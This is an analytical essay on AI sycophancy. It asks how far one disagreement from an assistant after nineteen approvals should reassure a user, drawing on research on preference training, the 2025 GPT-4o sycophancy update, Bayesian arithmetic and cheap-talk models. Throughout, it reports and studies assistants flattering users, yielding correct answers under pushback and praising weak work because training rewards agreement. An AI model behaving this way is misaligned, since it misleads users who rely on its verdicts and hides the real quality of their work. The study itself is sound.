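# What a single disagreement should tell users about an assistant's past agreement

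## Why does one disagreement seem to vouch for earlier praise?

In AI research, sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with users or praise them because that pleases them, whether or not their claims or work deserve it. It matters most to people who use an assistant as a critic, such as a writer who asks whether a chapter works or a programmer who asks whether a design is sound. They usually have no other reviewer at hand, so they look through the assistant's past verdicts for signs that its approval means something.

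A rare disagreement looks like an excellent sign. Suppose a user has shown an assistant nineteen drafts over several months, and the assistant praised every one. It replies to the twentieth that the central argument fails. The user is disappointed about the twentieth draft and, on reflection, reassured about the other nineteen. A flatterer would have praised this one too, the user thinks, so the earlier praise must have been sincere. Laid out in steps, the reasoning runs:

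1. An assistant that merely pleases would never disagree.
2. This assistant has disagreed.
3. So this assistant does not merely please.
4. So its nineteen favourable verdicts reflected the quality of the drafts.

The argument depends almost entirely on its opening premise, which users seldom state. Step 3 follows if the premise is true, but not if a pleasing assistant disagrees now and then, because such an assistant could also have produced the twentieth verdict. Step 4 has a separate problem, because an assistant can do more than please and still have praised weak drafts, for instance by setting a low bar. The inference feels compelling because the disagreement does show that the assistant doesn't praise everything it receives, though praising everything is only the crudest form of sycophancy.

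### Agreement, praise and honesty

Agreement is an assistant's favourable verdict on a user's claim, plan or piece of work. Praise is agreement that rates the quality of the user's work, reasoning or person. Disagreement is an unfavourable verdict on something the user has put forward. The nineteen verdicts in the example are praise, but most research on sycophancy has not focused on praise.

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers. It sorted the behaviours in them by whether the assistant responds to the user's position (a factual claim or an opinion) or to the user as a person (abilities or feelings), and by whether it does so explicitly or implicitly, through tone, framing or omission. Forty-four papers covered assistants that openly give up a correct answer in favour of the user's error. Only 12 covered open praise of the user's abilities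 or work, and one covered the category that includes quietly lowering the standard.

Ye and colleagues point out that Google's Gemini family ranked as the most sycophantic on a test of factual rebuttals and the least sycophantic on a test of personal advice. An assistant that stands firm on facts may therefore still flatter people about their writing. Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 researchers, of whom 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, though the researchers disagreed a good deal over which behaviours count. On a scale from −3 to +3, unwarranted praise scored 1.74 and deferential language only 0.21, so a critic who is merely soft might not count as sycophantic at all.

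Dictionaries define a sycophant by motive, as someone who offers insincere praise for gain. Ye and colleagues instead treat sycophancy as a pattern in a model's outputs, since researchers can rarely observe intent. The user's word "sincere" also needs to be defined by behaviour. An assistant is honest, in the sense that matters here, if it would have given a different verdict had the work been worse. Anyone could in principle test this by adding a flaw to the seventh draft's argument, submitting the damaged draft, and seeing whether the assistant still praises it. The test requires no theory of what the assistant believes, or whether it believes anything. It is also closer to what the user wants to know, because the user learns nothing about the draft from praise the assistant would have given anyway.

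An older experiment reversed this comparison by keeping the work fixed and changing what the user said about it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked five assistants for comments on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems. They then repeated the request with an added sentence in which the user claimed to have written the text, to like it or to dislike it. The comments were more positive when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it. Passing this test is not enough to make an assistant honest in the sense above, because an assistant that praised every text equally would also pass, but would be useless as a critic.

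### Three explanations of the same record

Nineteen approvals and one objection fit at least three accounts of the assistant.

The assistant may be a good judge that praised nineteen drafts because they were sound and criticized the twentieth because it was not. The user settles on this explanation.

The assistant may be a lenient judge. Its verdicts depend on the work, but its standard is low, and only the twentieth draft failed to meet it. Such an assistant points out large differences in quality but not small ones, so it would have praised the seventh draft unless that draft had been much worse. In that case, the user can conclude from the praise that the earlier drafts weren't terrible, but not that they were good.

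The assistant may instead aim to please, with verdicts that depend more on what the user would like to hear than on the work. Such an assistant could still disagree if a fault was so plain that approval would have looked foolish. It could also disagree because the user had voiced doubts about the draft or asked for harsh criticism, and an objection was therefore the pleasing reply.

An assistant's inability to judge the work complicates all three. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) separates sycophancy from failures of competence, which occur even when the user has signalled no view. An assistant that approves a broken proof because it cannot follow the proof is not flattering the user. This distinction is essential for the developer who has to repair the assistant, but it makes little difference to the user deciding whether to rely on the approval.

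### How training can reward agreement

Whether the user's hidden premise holds depends on what kind of pleaser an assistant becomes in training. Developers usually train a chat assistant in stages. The model first learns to predict text (pretraining), then to imitate sample answers (supervised fine-tuning). In preference training, people or other models compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. In the common version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model called the reward model learns to predict those choices, and the assistant learns to produce answers that it scores highly. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, training rewards the assistant for agreeing.

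Sharma and colleagues looked for that lean in 15,000 comparisons from a dataset that Anthropic had used for training. They had GPT-4 label each pair of answers on 23 features, such as whether one was more truthful or more polite, then fitted a statistical model that used the labels to predict which answer the human chose. Matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and truthful answers also had an advantage.

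Shapira and colleagues worked out when optimisation enlarges such a lean. In their idealised model, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how hard the training pushes, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Let p be the chance that the model endorses a user's false belief before this stage. The change in that chance is

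p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average multiplier for agreeing answers, m₀ the average for correcting answers, and Z the rescaling constant. Agreement grows exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀. How much it grows depends on p(1 − p), which is largest when the model is undecided and close to zero when it is sure. Say agreeing answers carry one and a half times the weight of corrections. A model that was evenly split goes from 50% agreement to 60%, while a model that was nearly certain the user was wrong goes from 2% to 3%.

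They also measured how often real reward models favor agreement. For each question, in which the user held a false belief, they scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then generated several answers and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, agreement rose on those questions and fell on the questions where corrections scored higher.

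This counts against the hidden premise. The same reward trains an assistant to flatter users on some questions and correct them on others. The assistant learns to disagree when the error is plain and give way when there is room for doubt, as there nearly always is about the merits of a draft. These results concern factual questions, so applying them to praise for writing is an extrapolation, but nothing in the mechanism produces a flatterer that never objects.

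User ratings can have the same effect in a widely used product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In its early assessment, the company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update did well in standard evaluations and users in a small trial liked it, but some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it within days.

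Later work has made it seem less likely that preference training is the only cause of sycophancy. In Ye and colleagues' survey, 88.7% of the experts agreed that it is the primary cause. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested that view on three families of open models whose developers had published a version from every stage of training. Before preference training, the fine-tuned versions already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy measured after it. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. However, the models were small, and much of their fine-tuning data came from larger models that had gone through preference training, so human ratings may have influenced the small models indirectly.

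In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in one of the same families. They measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects to it, which is called pushback. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the rate rose from 12% to 32% at the preference stage, though the training data held no overt examples of the behaviour. Much of that data paired answers from a large model, marked as preferred, with answers from a small one, and the large model was far more prone to abandon correct answers under pushback. When the researchers swapped the labels, the rate fell to 0.6%. People's liking for flattery played no direct part, since models had written the answers. On a different pushback test, Yang and colleagues saw a rise of only 3.3 points at the same stage, so the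 size of the effect depends heavily on the measure. For another family, Tülu 3, both groups saw a slight fall.

Some of the conflict disappears when two kinds of sycophancy are considered separately. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared 13 versions of models from five lineages on multiple-choice questions in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Straight after pretraining, every model deferred to claims that the user put in the question. Giving up a stated answer under a bare objection was largely absent at that point but appeared in every later version they could test, and in one lineage it had already peaked after fine-tuning. Sharma and colleagues' finding that preference data can favour agreement therefore still stands, with preference data as one source of sycophancy among several.

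### What a verdict is worth

A medical test shows why a believable objection need not make the approvals believable. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* gives figures for a stool test for bowel cancer. Of the people screened, 0.3% have the disease. The test detects half of them and wrongly gives a positive result for 3% of healthy people. Among 10,000 people, 30 have cancer, of whom 15 test positive and 15 test negative. Of the 9,970 healthy people, about 299 test positive. A positive result is correct in 15 cases out of 314, or about 5%.

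Bayes' rule is the general form of this count. It says that the odds after a piece of evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. A positive stool test is 50% likely with cancer and 3% likely without, a ratio of about 17. An all-clear is 97% likely in a healthy person and 50% likely in a sick one, a ratio of just under 2. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* uses a mammogram as its example, with an assumed detection rate of 90% and false alarms in 9% of healthy women. Side by side, the two tests look like this:

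| Test | A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by | An all-clear multiplies the odds of health by |
|---|---|---|
| Stool test | 17 | 1.9 |
| Mammogram | 10 | 9 |

Of the two tests, the stool test's positive result is stronger evidence of cancer, but its negative result is much weaker evidence against it. Anyone who judged its negative results by the reliability of its positive ones would be badly misled, and people are poor at this kind of calculation. When researchers gave 24 experienced physicians the stool-test figures and asked how likely cancer was after a positive result, their answers ranged from 1% to 99%. A meta-analysis cited in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* found that 76% of participants, including medical professionals, could not work out what a positive test means.

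An assistant's review of a draft is like a medical test in which a fault is the disease, disagreement is a positive result and approval is a negative one. The base rate is the share of the user's work that is sound. The detection rate is the share of faulty work the assistant disagrees with, and the false-agreement rate is the share of faulty work it approves. Suppose 60 of a user's 100 drafts are sound and the assistant never criticises a sound one. If its detection rate is 80%, it approves the 60 sound drafts and 8 faulty ones, so 88% of approved drafts are sound. If its detection rate is 10%, it approves the 60 sound drafts and 36 faulty ones, so 62.5% of approved drafts are sound, barely above the 60% base rate.

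Every objection from either assistant is correct. A user who checked the twentieth draft and found the fault would have good reason to trust the next objection, but could easily extend that trust to the nineteen approvals without justification. In terms of Bayes' rule, the hidden premise is that an assistant that aims to please has zero probability of ever disagreeing. The assistant with the 10% detection rate disagrees on 4 drafts in 100, close to the one in twenty that reassured the user. How reassured the user should be depends as much on the nineteen approvals as on the one objection.

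## How far should one disagreement move a careful user?

The answer depends on how often an honest assistant would disagree with this particular user and how often a pleasing one would. Suppose 70% of the user's drafts are sound. In the simplest case, an honest assistant approves exactly those drafts and disagrees with the other 30%. A pleasing assistant approves all the sound drafts and five in six of the faulty ones, so it disagrees with only 5% of all drafts. The user doesn't know which assistant they have and, before seeing any verdict, thinks the two equally likely.

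A disagreement is then six times as likely from the honest assistant as from the pleasing one. If the user had submitted only one draft and the assistant had objected to it, the chance that the assistant is honest would rise from 50% to 86%. The user's instinct about the twentieth verdict is therefore sound when that verdict is considered alone.

The nineteen agreements suggest that the assistant is the pleasing one. Each is 95% likely from the pleasing assistant and 70% likely from the honest one, a ratio of about 1.36. One agreement is weak evidence, but the combined ratio for nineteen is (0.95/0.70)^19, or about 331. The disagreement favors the honest assistant by a factor of six, which reduces the odds that the assistant is the pleasing one to about 55 to 1.

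Counting users gives the same result. Suppose 1,000 such users have an honest assistant, another 1,000 have a pleasing one, and each user submits twenty drafts. The average user in the honest group hears six objections, and only about 7 users in that group hear exactly one, compared with about 377 in the pleasing group. A user who hears exactly one objection in twenty drafts therefore almost certainly belongs to the pleasing group.

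The disagreement cut the odds against the assistant being honest from 331:1 to 55:1, the same sixfold change it would have made without the earlier agreements. But the probability that the assistant was honest only rose from 0.3% to 1.8%, because the earlier agreements had already made it so low. If each verdict depends only on the draft and the type of assistant, the odds would be the same if the assistant had objected to the first draft and then complimented the next nineteen.

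A lenient judge that objects only to the worst sixth of faulty drafts disagrees at the same rates as the pleasing assistant, so the odds are the same.

### How many agreements outweigh one disagreement?

The record is evenly balanced when the agreements have exactly cancelled the disagreement. If k is the number of agreements for each disagreement, that happens when

(0.95/0.70)^k = 6

and taking logarithms gives

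k = ln 6 / ln(0.95/0.70) = 1.792 / 0.305 ≈ 5.9

So about six agreements outweigh one disagreement. For other rates, the ratio of the two disagreement rates replaces the 6, and the ratio of the two agreement rates replaces 0.95/0.70.

In a record shorter than that, the disagreement is good evidence of honesty. After one compliment and one objection, the odds are 4.4 to 1 that the assistant is honest. After three compliments and one objection, they are still 2.4 to 1. A late objection is so persuasive because it is surprising after a long run of praise, but that run has already made honesty improbable.

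The user should count separate pieces of evidence, which may be fewer than the number of replies. Suppose the nineteen praised drafts were versions of only four stories, and the assistant's opinion of each story never changed between versions. The user then has something closer to four agreements and one disagreement, which favours honesty by 1.8 to 1. A user who has been revising one manuscript for months therefore has much less evidence for or against the assistant's honesty than the number of replies suggests.

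### What the earlier praise is worth afterwards

The user mostly wants to know whether the old drafts are sound, such as the seventh, which the assistant praised. If the assistant is honest, that draft is certainly sound. If the assistant is pleasing, 70 of every 95 drafts it approves are sound, so the chance is 74%. For a user who is unsure which kind of assistant it is, the chance is the average of 100% and 74%, weighted by how likely each kind is.

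Consider a user who thinks only about the praise for the seventh draft and the later objection. The odds of honesty are 4.4 to 1, or 82%, so the chance that the draft is sound is

0.82 × 100% + 0.18 × 74% ≈ 95%

Before the objection, the same user would have put it at 85%. The user feels reassured by this change, and would be right to if those two verdicts were the whole record. Given the full record, the chance that the assistant is honest is under 2%, and the seventh draft is about 74% likely to be sound. The objection, which was the twentieth verdict, raised that likelihood by less than half a percentage point.

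| Agreements alongside one disagreement | Odds from the record | Chance that a praised draft is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 to 1 for honest | 95% |
| 3 | 2.4 to 1 for honest | 92% |
| 5 | 1.3 to 1 for honest | 89% |
| 6 | about even | 87% |
| 10 | 3.5 to 1 for pleasing | 79% |
| 19 | 55 to 1 for pleasing | 74% |

The user who ends at 95% does the arithmetic correctly but decides what the assistant is like from the objection alone, then reinterprets the nineteen compliments in light of that decision. The compliments should have counted as evidence about the assistant first. Over the whole record, the user who believes all nineteen drafts are sound should expect about five of them to be faulty.

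The inference fails even if the user starts with a strong belief in the assistant's honesty. A user who began 90% sure would be only about 14% sure after seeing the record, and would put the seventh draft at 77%. To end at 50%, the user would have had to start more than 98% sure.

### A user who is nearly always right

The figures above assume that three in ten of the user's drafts are faulty. An honest assistant has less to disagree with when the user writes very well. Suppose that 92% of the drafts are sound, so that an honest assistant disagrees 8% of the time, and that the pleasing assistant still disagrees 5% of the time. The disagreement then favours honesty by only 1.6 to 1. Each agreement favours the pleasing assistant by 0.95/0.92, so nineteen agreements favour it by 1.84 to 1. Together, the disagreement and the nineteen agreements favour the pleasing assistant by 1.15 to 1, which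 is very weak evidence.

In that version the pleasing assistant is also a better critic, since it catches five in eight faulty drafts. If it still caught only one in six, it would disagree with this writer about 1.3% of the time, and the record would favour honesty by 1.6 to 1. So an assistant with the same habits produces a record that counts strongly against its honesty when the writer is average, but slightly in favour of it when the writer is excellent. A praised draft from the excellent writer is very likely to be sound whether the assistant is honest or pleasing, mainly because the writer is good.

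To interpret the record, then, the user needs to know the base rate, and many people consult an assistant precisely because they don't know how good their work is. Counting agreements cannot tell them. If the assistant never criticises sound work, its agreement rate is

b + (1 − b)f

where b is the base rate and f is the false-agreement rate. Very different pairs of values give 95%:

| Drafts that are sound | Faulty drafts the assistant approves | Agreement rate | Praised drafts that are sound |
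|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | none | 95% | 100% |
| 90% | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| 70% | 83% | 95% | 74% |
| 50% | 90% | 95% | 53% |

A skilled user with an honest assistant and a mediocre user with a flatterer can see the same amount of agreement, no matter how many answers they count. A strategic adviser could exploit this. *Bayesian Doublespeak* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2023) describes a bad sender whose messages could plausibly have come from a good sender in a different state of the world, and receivers still disagree about the state after infinitely many messages.

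Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is with a test of unknown accuracy. The share of positive results depends on how many people are ill, how many of them the test detects, and how many healthy people it clears. Lewis and Torgerson (2012) point out in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* that this leaves three unknowns and one observed number. Researchers often overlook this. Lewis and Torgerson cite a review of 69 prevalence studies done without a reliable reference test, none of which estimated the true prevalence or indicated how accurate its test was.

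Extra data can break the tie. Two tests applied to two populations with different rates of disease give six independent counts for six unknowns, provided that the tests err independently. A writer could do something similar by having two assistants review both the writer's drafts and a colleague's, but the assistants' errors may not be independent. *A Dirichlet‐Multinomial Gibbs Algorithm for Assessing the Accuracy of Binary Tests* (Kadane, 2026) analyses four tests for chlamydia and groups two of them because both detect the bacterium's DNA, so a mistake by one may recur in the other. Two assistants with similar training might likewise overlook the same faults, and approval from both would then be little more informative than approval from one.

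Outside knowledge also helps. Kadane notes that someone with a definite prior belief still learns from data that could not settle the question alone. A writer who knows that editors have returned a third of past submissions for good reason can estimate the base rate without relying on the assistant. With that estimate, the writer can again learn something about the assistant from how often it agrees.

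### A limit on frequent agreement

One result holds for any assistant, honest or not, and needs no assumption about types. Let p be the user's probability that a draft is sound before the verdict. It will become p_A if the assistant agrees, which the user expects with probability a, and p_D if it disagrees, which has probability d = 1 − a. By the law of total expectation, the average of the two later beliefs, weighted by how likely each is, must equal the present one:

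p = a·p_A + d·p_D

If the average were higher, the user would already have reason to be more confident. Since a and d add up to one, p also equals a·p + d·p. Setting the two expressions equal and collecting terms gives

p_A − p = (d/a) × (p − p_D)

An agreement should raise a user's confidence by the amount a disagreement would lower it, multiplied by the ratio of disagreements to agreements. If the assistant disagrees 5% of the time, that ratio is 1 to 19. Even if a disagreement would lower the user's confidence that a draft is sound from 70% to zero, an agreement can add only a nineteenth of 70 points, or 3.7, which gives the 74% figure. The same formula applies to an expected grade. If a disagreement would lower it by 38 points, an agreement can raise it by only 2.

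The same limit applies to an honest assistant. When it reviews a writer whose drafts are 95% sound, its approval raises the chance that a draft is sound from 95% to 100%. That 5-point rise is again a nineteenth of the 95-point fall that its disapproval would cause. Its praise is completely reliable, but the writer learns very little from it because they were nearly sure beforehand.

The formula also applies to trust in the assistant, with the signs reversed. The user who began undecided between the two assistants expected a disagreement with probability 17.5%. A disagreement would raise the chance that the assistant is honest by 36 points, and an agreement would lower it by about 8. No single agreement looks suspicious, so a user can receive nineteen of them without noticing how far the odds of honesty have fallen.

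Information theory gives a similar bound in bits, where one bit is the information from a fair coin toss. By Bayes' rule, an event with probability 0.95 can multiply the probability of any hypothesis by at most 1/0.95. An agreement that was 95% predictable therefore carries at most log₂(1/0.95), or 0.074 bits. Nineteen agreements in a row, each 95% predictable when it came, carry at most 1.4 bits in total. A single disagreement with probability 5% can carry up to 4.3 bits.

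These limits apply to the bare verdict, but an assistant's reply usually contains more. If the assistant calls most drafts good and one in ten excellent, the user could not have predicted "excellent" with 95% confidence, and the word may give them more than three bits of information, provided that the assistant's choice of word depends on the draft. A reply that explains why a particular step in an argument works gives the user something to check, unlike stock approval, which the user could have written in advance.

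### When the rates are guesses

The figure of 55 to 1 came from exact rates that no user has. Some of them matter much more than others.

For a writer whose work is 70% sound, the record still favours the pleasing assistant by 24 to 1 if that assistant disagrees with 1% of drafts instead of 5%, and by nearly 3 to 1 if it disagrees with one in a thousand. The single objection outweighs the nineteen compliments only if the pleasing assistant disagrees with fewer than about one draft in 2,900. The user's conclusion therefore follows only if a flatterer almost never disagrees.

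Choosing 5% is somewhat unfair, though, because it is the rate that best fits one objection in twenty. A user who knows only that the rate is below the honest assistant's 30% might treat every value from 0 to 30% as equally likely, which lowers the odds for the pleasing assistant to 23 to 1. If we instead allow the honest assistant to miss a fifth of the faulty drafts, the odds fall to about 14 to 1. Both results still strongly favor the pleasing assistant.

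Doubt about the base rate has a far larger effect. Suppose the user thinks it equally likely that 70% or 92% of the drafts are sound, and the pleasing assistant approves five in six of the faulty ones in both cases. The odds of 55 to 1 collapse to 1.7 to 1. After the whole record, the four possibilities have these probabilities:

| | Honest assistant | Pleasing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 92% of drafts are sound | 36% | 22% |
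| 70% of drafts are sound | 1% | 41% |

The record nearly rules out the possibility that the user is an average writer with an honest assistant. Either the user is a good writer or the assistant is flattering them, and people are likely to prefer the first explanation. The seventh draft is now about 88% likely to be sound, compared with 81% before any verdict.

More verdicts would eventually distinguish these cases, because they imply different rates of disagreement, but not cases that imply the same rate, such as the four rows of the earlier table. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) studies this situation in general. Two people watch the same endless series of signals, but neither is certain how the signals relate to the truth. Both learn how frequent each signal is, but their conclusions depend on how plausible each person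 initially found that frequency under the rival explanations. Two users with identical records could therefore reasonably disagree for ever about the same assistant.

Even a very small uncertainty can have this effect, though not every form of it does. Acemoglu and colleagues analyse a standard example in which disagreement lasts if people give a fair amount of probability to rates far from their best guess, but not if they treat such rates as extremely unlikely. They also show that beliefs can be close for a long period in the middle, when there is enough data to correct rough first impressions but not enough for finer differences to matter.

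One of their examples shows why more praise can be less convincing. A university president is considering a candidate for promotion, and the head of department has told her that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Three articles in that journal impress her, and five impress her more. If the candidate had 2,000, she would begin to doubt what she had been told about the journal. Somewhere in between, an additional article stops helping the candidate. An assistant's praise can reach the same point. For the writer with 70% sound drafts and known rates, it does so with the first compliment, because every compliment makes it less likely that the assistant is honest.

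### Learning a source's reliability from its reports

Philosophers have built formal models of this problem, in which a listener must judge a claim and the source of the claim at the same time. One of the best known comes from Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*. A source in their model is either fully reliable, and reports the truth, or fully unreliable, and gives a positive report with a fixed probability whatever the truth is. Let r be the listener's initial trust, b the probability that the claim is true and q the unreliable source's rate of positive reports. After one positive report, trust becomes

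b·r / (b·r + q(1 − r))

which is higher than r only if b is greater than q. Praise raises trust, in other words, only if sound work is more common than empty praise. With b at 70%, q at 95% and r at 50%, one compliment lowers trust to 42%, as in the two-assistant calculation. If the unreliable source tossed a coin instead, the same compliment would raise trust to 58%.

In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a second favourable report can also lower the listener's confidence in the hypothesis it supports. Suppose a new novelist thinks it 50% likely that she has talent. A talented novelist's chapters work 40% of the time and an untalented one's 10% of the time. She also thinks it 50% likely that her assistant is reliable, and an unreliable one would praise nine chapters in ten. Praise for the first chapter raises her confidence in her talent to 57%, but praise for the second lowers it to 54%, and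 praise for the third to 52%. Even a talented novelist's chapters usually fail, so repeated praise is mostly evidence that the assistant praises nearly everything. Bovens and Hartmann found that the effect is most widespread when the source is probably unreliable, an unreliable source would usually give positive reports, and each report concerns only weak evidence for the hypothesis. The effect does not occur when the source repeats its report on a single item. In that case, a second positive report always raises confidence in the hypothesis in their model.

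Olsson's 2011 model leads to the opposite advice. It allows the source any degree of reliability, from always right to always wrong, but treats positive and negative reports alike. A source that is right about 80% of sound drafts is also right about 80% of faulty ones, so the model excludes an assistant that tends to praise both. Suppose a user starts with average trust of 67% and thinks a draft is 70% likely to be sound. Praise for the draft raises trust to 71%, because it matches what the user already believed, and an objection lowers it to 62%. Whether praise should raise or lower trust depends on whether the user has considered that the assistant might be biased towards agreement.

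In both models, the listener judges a source by how well its reports fit the listener's own beliefs. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) gives the example of someone who announces that the Earth is flat. The listener finds the claim very slightly more likely and the speaker much less reliable. The method is intuitive, and an experiment by Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch supported the Bovens–Hartmann model as a description of how people revise their view of a source.

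Updating trust in a source based on its reports has performed poorly as a way of finding out the truth. In *Formal models of source reliability*, Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) simulated listeners who received ten reports on a single claim from a source of unknown quality. Some listeners updated their trust after each report using one of the two models, and others kept it fixed at about two-thirds. The two groups' final beliefs were about equally accurate. Listeners who began by trusting a systematically misleading source did not discover the problem, because its reports agreed with one another and the listeners had nothing else to compare them with. Telling listeners how often such claims were true improved their estimates of the source, especially when the claims were nearly always true or nearly always false, but improved the accuracy of their beliefs much less.

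The difficulty that Merdes and colleagues identify also applies to a user with twenty drafts, even though each verdict concerns a new item. When a listener adjusts their trust after each report and uses the adjusted trust to interpret the next, the result depends on the order of the reports. In the simulations of von Sydow and colleagues, this feedback could lead listeners who shared their views to treat contrary reports as support for what they already believed. A user who thinks well of the work, trusts the assistant for agreeing, and then thinks better of the work because a trusted assistant approved it is in the same loop, and has learned nothing about the work or the assistant.

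An adviser who aims to please benefits when listeners trust people who agree with them. Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm (2022), in *A Reputation Game Simulation*, simulated a society whose members try to appear honest. Listeners detect lies largely by comparing a statement with their own opinion, so liars track what each listener believes and send back a slightly altered version of it. The simulation assumes this strategy, so it is not a finding, but it shows why agreement with a listener's view is a weak test of honesty once the speaker knows that view.

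A listener can instead compare a source's reports with outcomes learned in some other way. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) compares this approach with judging a source by one's expectations, and identifies conditions in which no strategy helps. A user with twenty verdicts and no other reviewer has no such outcomes. That user could, however, submit work whose faults are already known, just as an archaeologist can check a dating technique on artefacts with dates carved into them.

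## What does the theory of advice say about an adviser who rarely disagrees?

The calculations so far used an assumed rate of disagreement for a pleasing assistant. Economists who study advice derive that rate from what the adviser wants and what the listener is ready to believe. They usually look for an equilibrium, in which the adviser could gain nothing by speaking differently and the listener interprets the adviser's words correctly. Depending on the model, one disagreement can prove that the adviser is acting in good faith or prove very little.

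The user who is reassured by the twentieth verdict treats it as a costly signal, reasoning that the assistant risked annoying them and so must have meant the criticism. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains what makes such a signal believable. In its example, employers can see an applicant's education but not how productive the applicant is. Some applicants are worth 1 to an employer and others 2. A unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. A more productive applicant who gets the education keeps 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is better than 1. A less productive applicant would keep only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so they don't get it. Education then identifies the more productive applicants, even though it doesn't raise their productivity.

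Education works as a signal only because it is harder for less productive applicants to get. If it were equally hard for everyone, all applicants would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it. Similarly, a risky objection is credible only if a flatterer has more to lose by making it than an honest critic does.

An assistant can produce "the central argument fails" as easily as "the central argument works", so any penalty for disagreeing must come from the user's reaction. A poor rating is one such penalty, and it is probably larger for an assistant that aims for good ratings. But a user who trusts the assistant more after an objection is rewarding it for disagreeing.

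Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender can send it without effort or penalty and the listener cannot verify it. A verdict on a draft, given without reasons, is cheap talk. It can still be informative if the adviser and the listener want partly the same thing.

### An adviser whose bias is known

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, introduced the standard model of cheap talk, and Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, works through a simple version of it. When that version is applied to drafts, a draft's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and only the adviser can see it. The user wants an accurate estimate of the quality. The adviser wants the user's estimate to be too high by a fixed amount b, and the user knows this. If b is 0.2 and a draft's quality is 0.3, the adviser would like the user to think it is 0.5.

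This adviser cannot credibly report an exact number. If the user believed the number, the adviser would add 0.2 to it. The user would expect this and subtract 0.2, so the adviser would add more. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium the adviser divides the quality scale into ranges and reveals only which range a draft falls in.

Suppose there are two messages, criticism for drafts below some cutoff c and praise for drafts above it. A user who hears criticism estimates the quality at the middle of the lower range, c/2. A user who hears praise estimates it at (1 + c)/2. If the draft is exactly at the cutoff, the adviser must be indifferent between the messages, since otherwise the cutoff would move. The adviser's preferred estimate, c + b, must therefore lie halfway between the user's two estimates:

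c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2]

which gives

c = 1/2 − 2b

With b at 0.2 the cutoff is 0.1, so the adviser criticises only the worst tenth of drafts. Criticism lowers the user's estimate from 0.50 to 0.05, while praise raises it only to 0.55. Other values of b give:

| Bias b | Drafts criticised | Estimate after criticism | Estimate after praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40% | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 0.10 | 30% | 0.15 | 0.65 |
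| 0.20 | 10% | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 0.225 | 5% | 0.025 | 0.525 |
| 0.25 or more | none | – | 0.50 |

The row with b at 0.225 matches the user's record of one objection in twenty. This adviser's verdicts are reliable in the sense that criticised drafts are always worse than praised ones. Yet a praised draft has only a 53% chance of being in the better half, compared with 50% before the adviser said anything.

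In this model, the user learns nothing about the adviser's character from the disagreement, because the user already knew the adviser's bias. The user learns only that the other nineteen drafts were above a low cutoff. A user who doesn't know the cutoff can learn a little more. If the user starts by treating every cutoff from 0 to 0.5 as equally likely, then after nineteen compliments and one objection, the user should expect the cutoff to be about 0.09 and the seventh draft's quality to be about 0.545. Without the objection, the estimate for that draft would have been 0.524.

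With a smaller bias, the adviser can use more than two grades, but each grade must cover a range 4b wider than the one below it. If b is 0.05, the adviser can use three grades, which cover qualities from 0 to 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47, and from 0.47 to 1. The lowest grade is quite precise, but the highest covers more than half of all drafts.

The adviser doesn't benefit from this vagueness, because the user allows for the bias and the user's estimates still average 0.5 over many drafts. Wolitzky notes that in this version of the model the adviser and the user both prefer more informative messages. But the adviser has no way to make a more detailed report believable.

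There is also always an equilibrium, which economists call babbling, in which the user ignores the adviser and the adviser therefore has no reason to say anything meaningful. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), whose argument Wolitzky summarises, gave a reason to expect a better outcome when the bias is small enough. An adviser known to favour high estimates should be able to admit credibly that a draft is as bad as possible. If b is 0.2 and the draft's quality is 0, the adviser wants the user to estimate it at 0.2. A user who ignores the adviser will estimate it at 0.5, which is 0.3 too high for the adviser, while a user who believes the admission will estimate it at 0, which is only 0.2 too low, so the adviser prefers to admit the fault. If b is above 0.25, the adviser prefers to be ignored.

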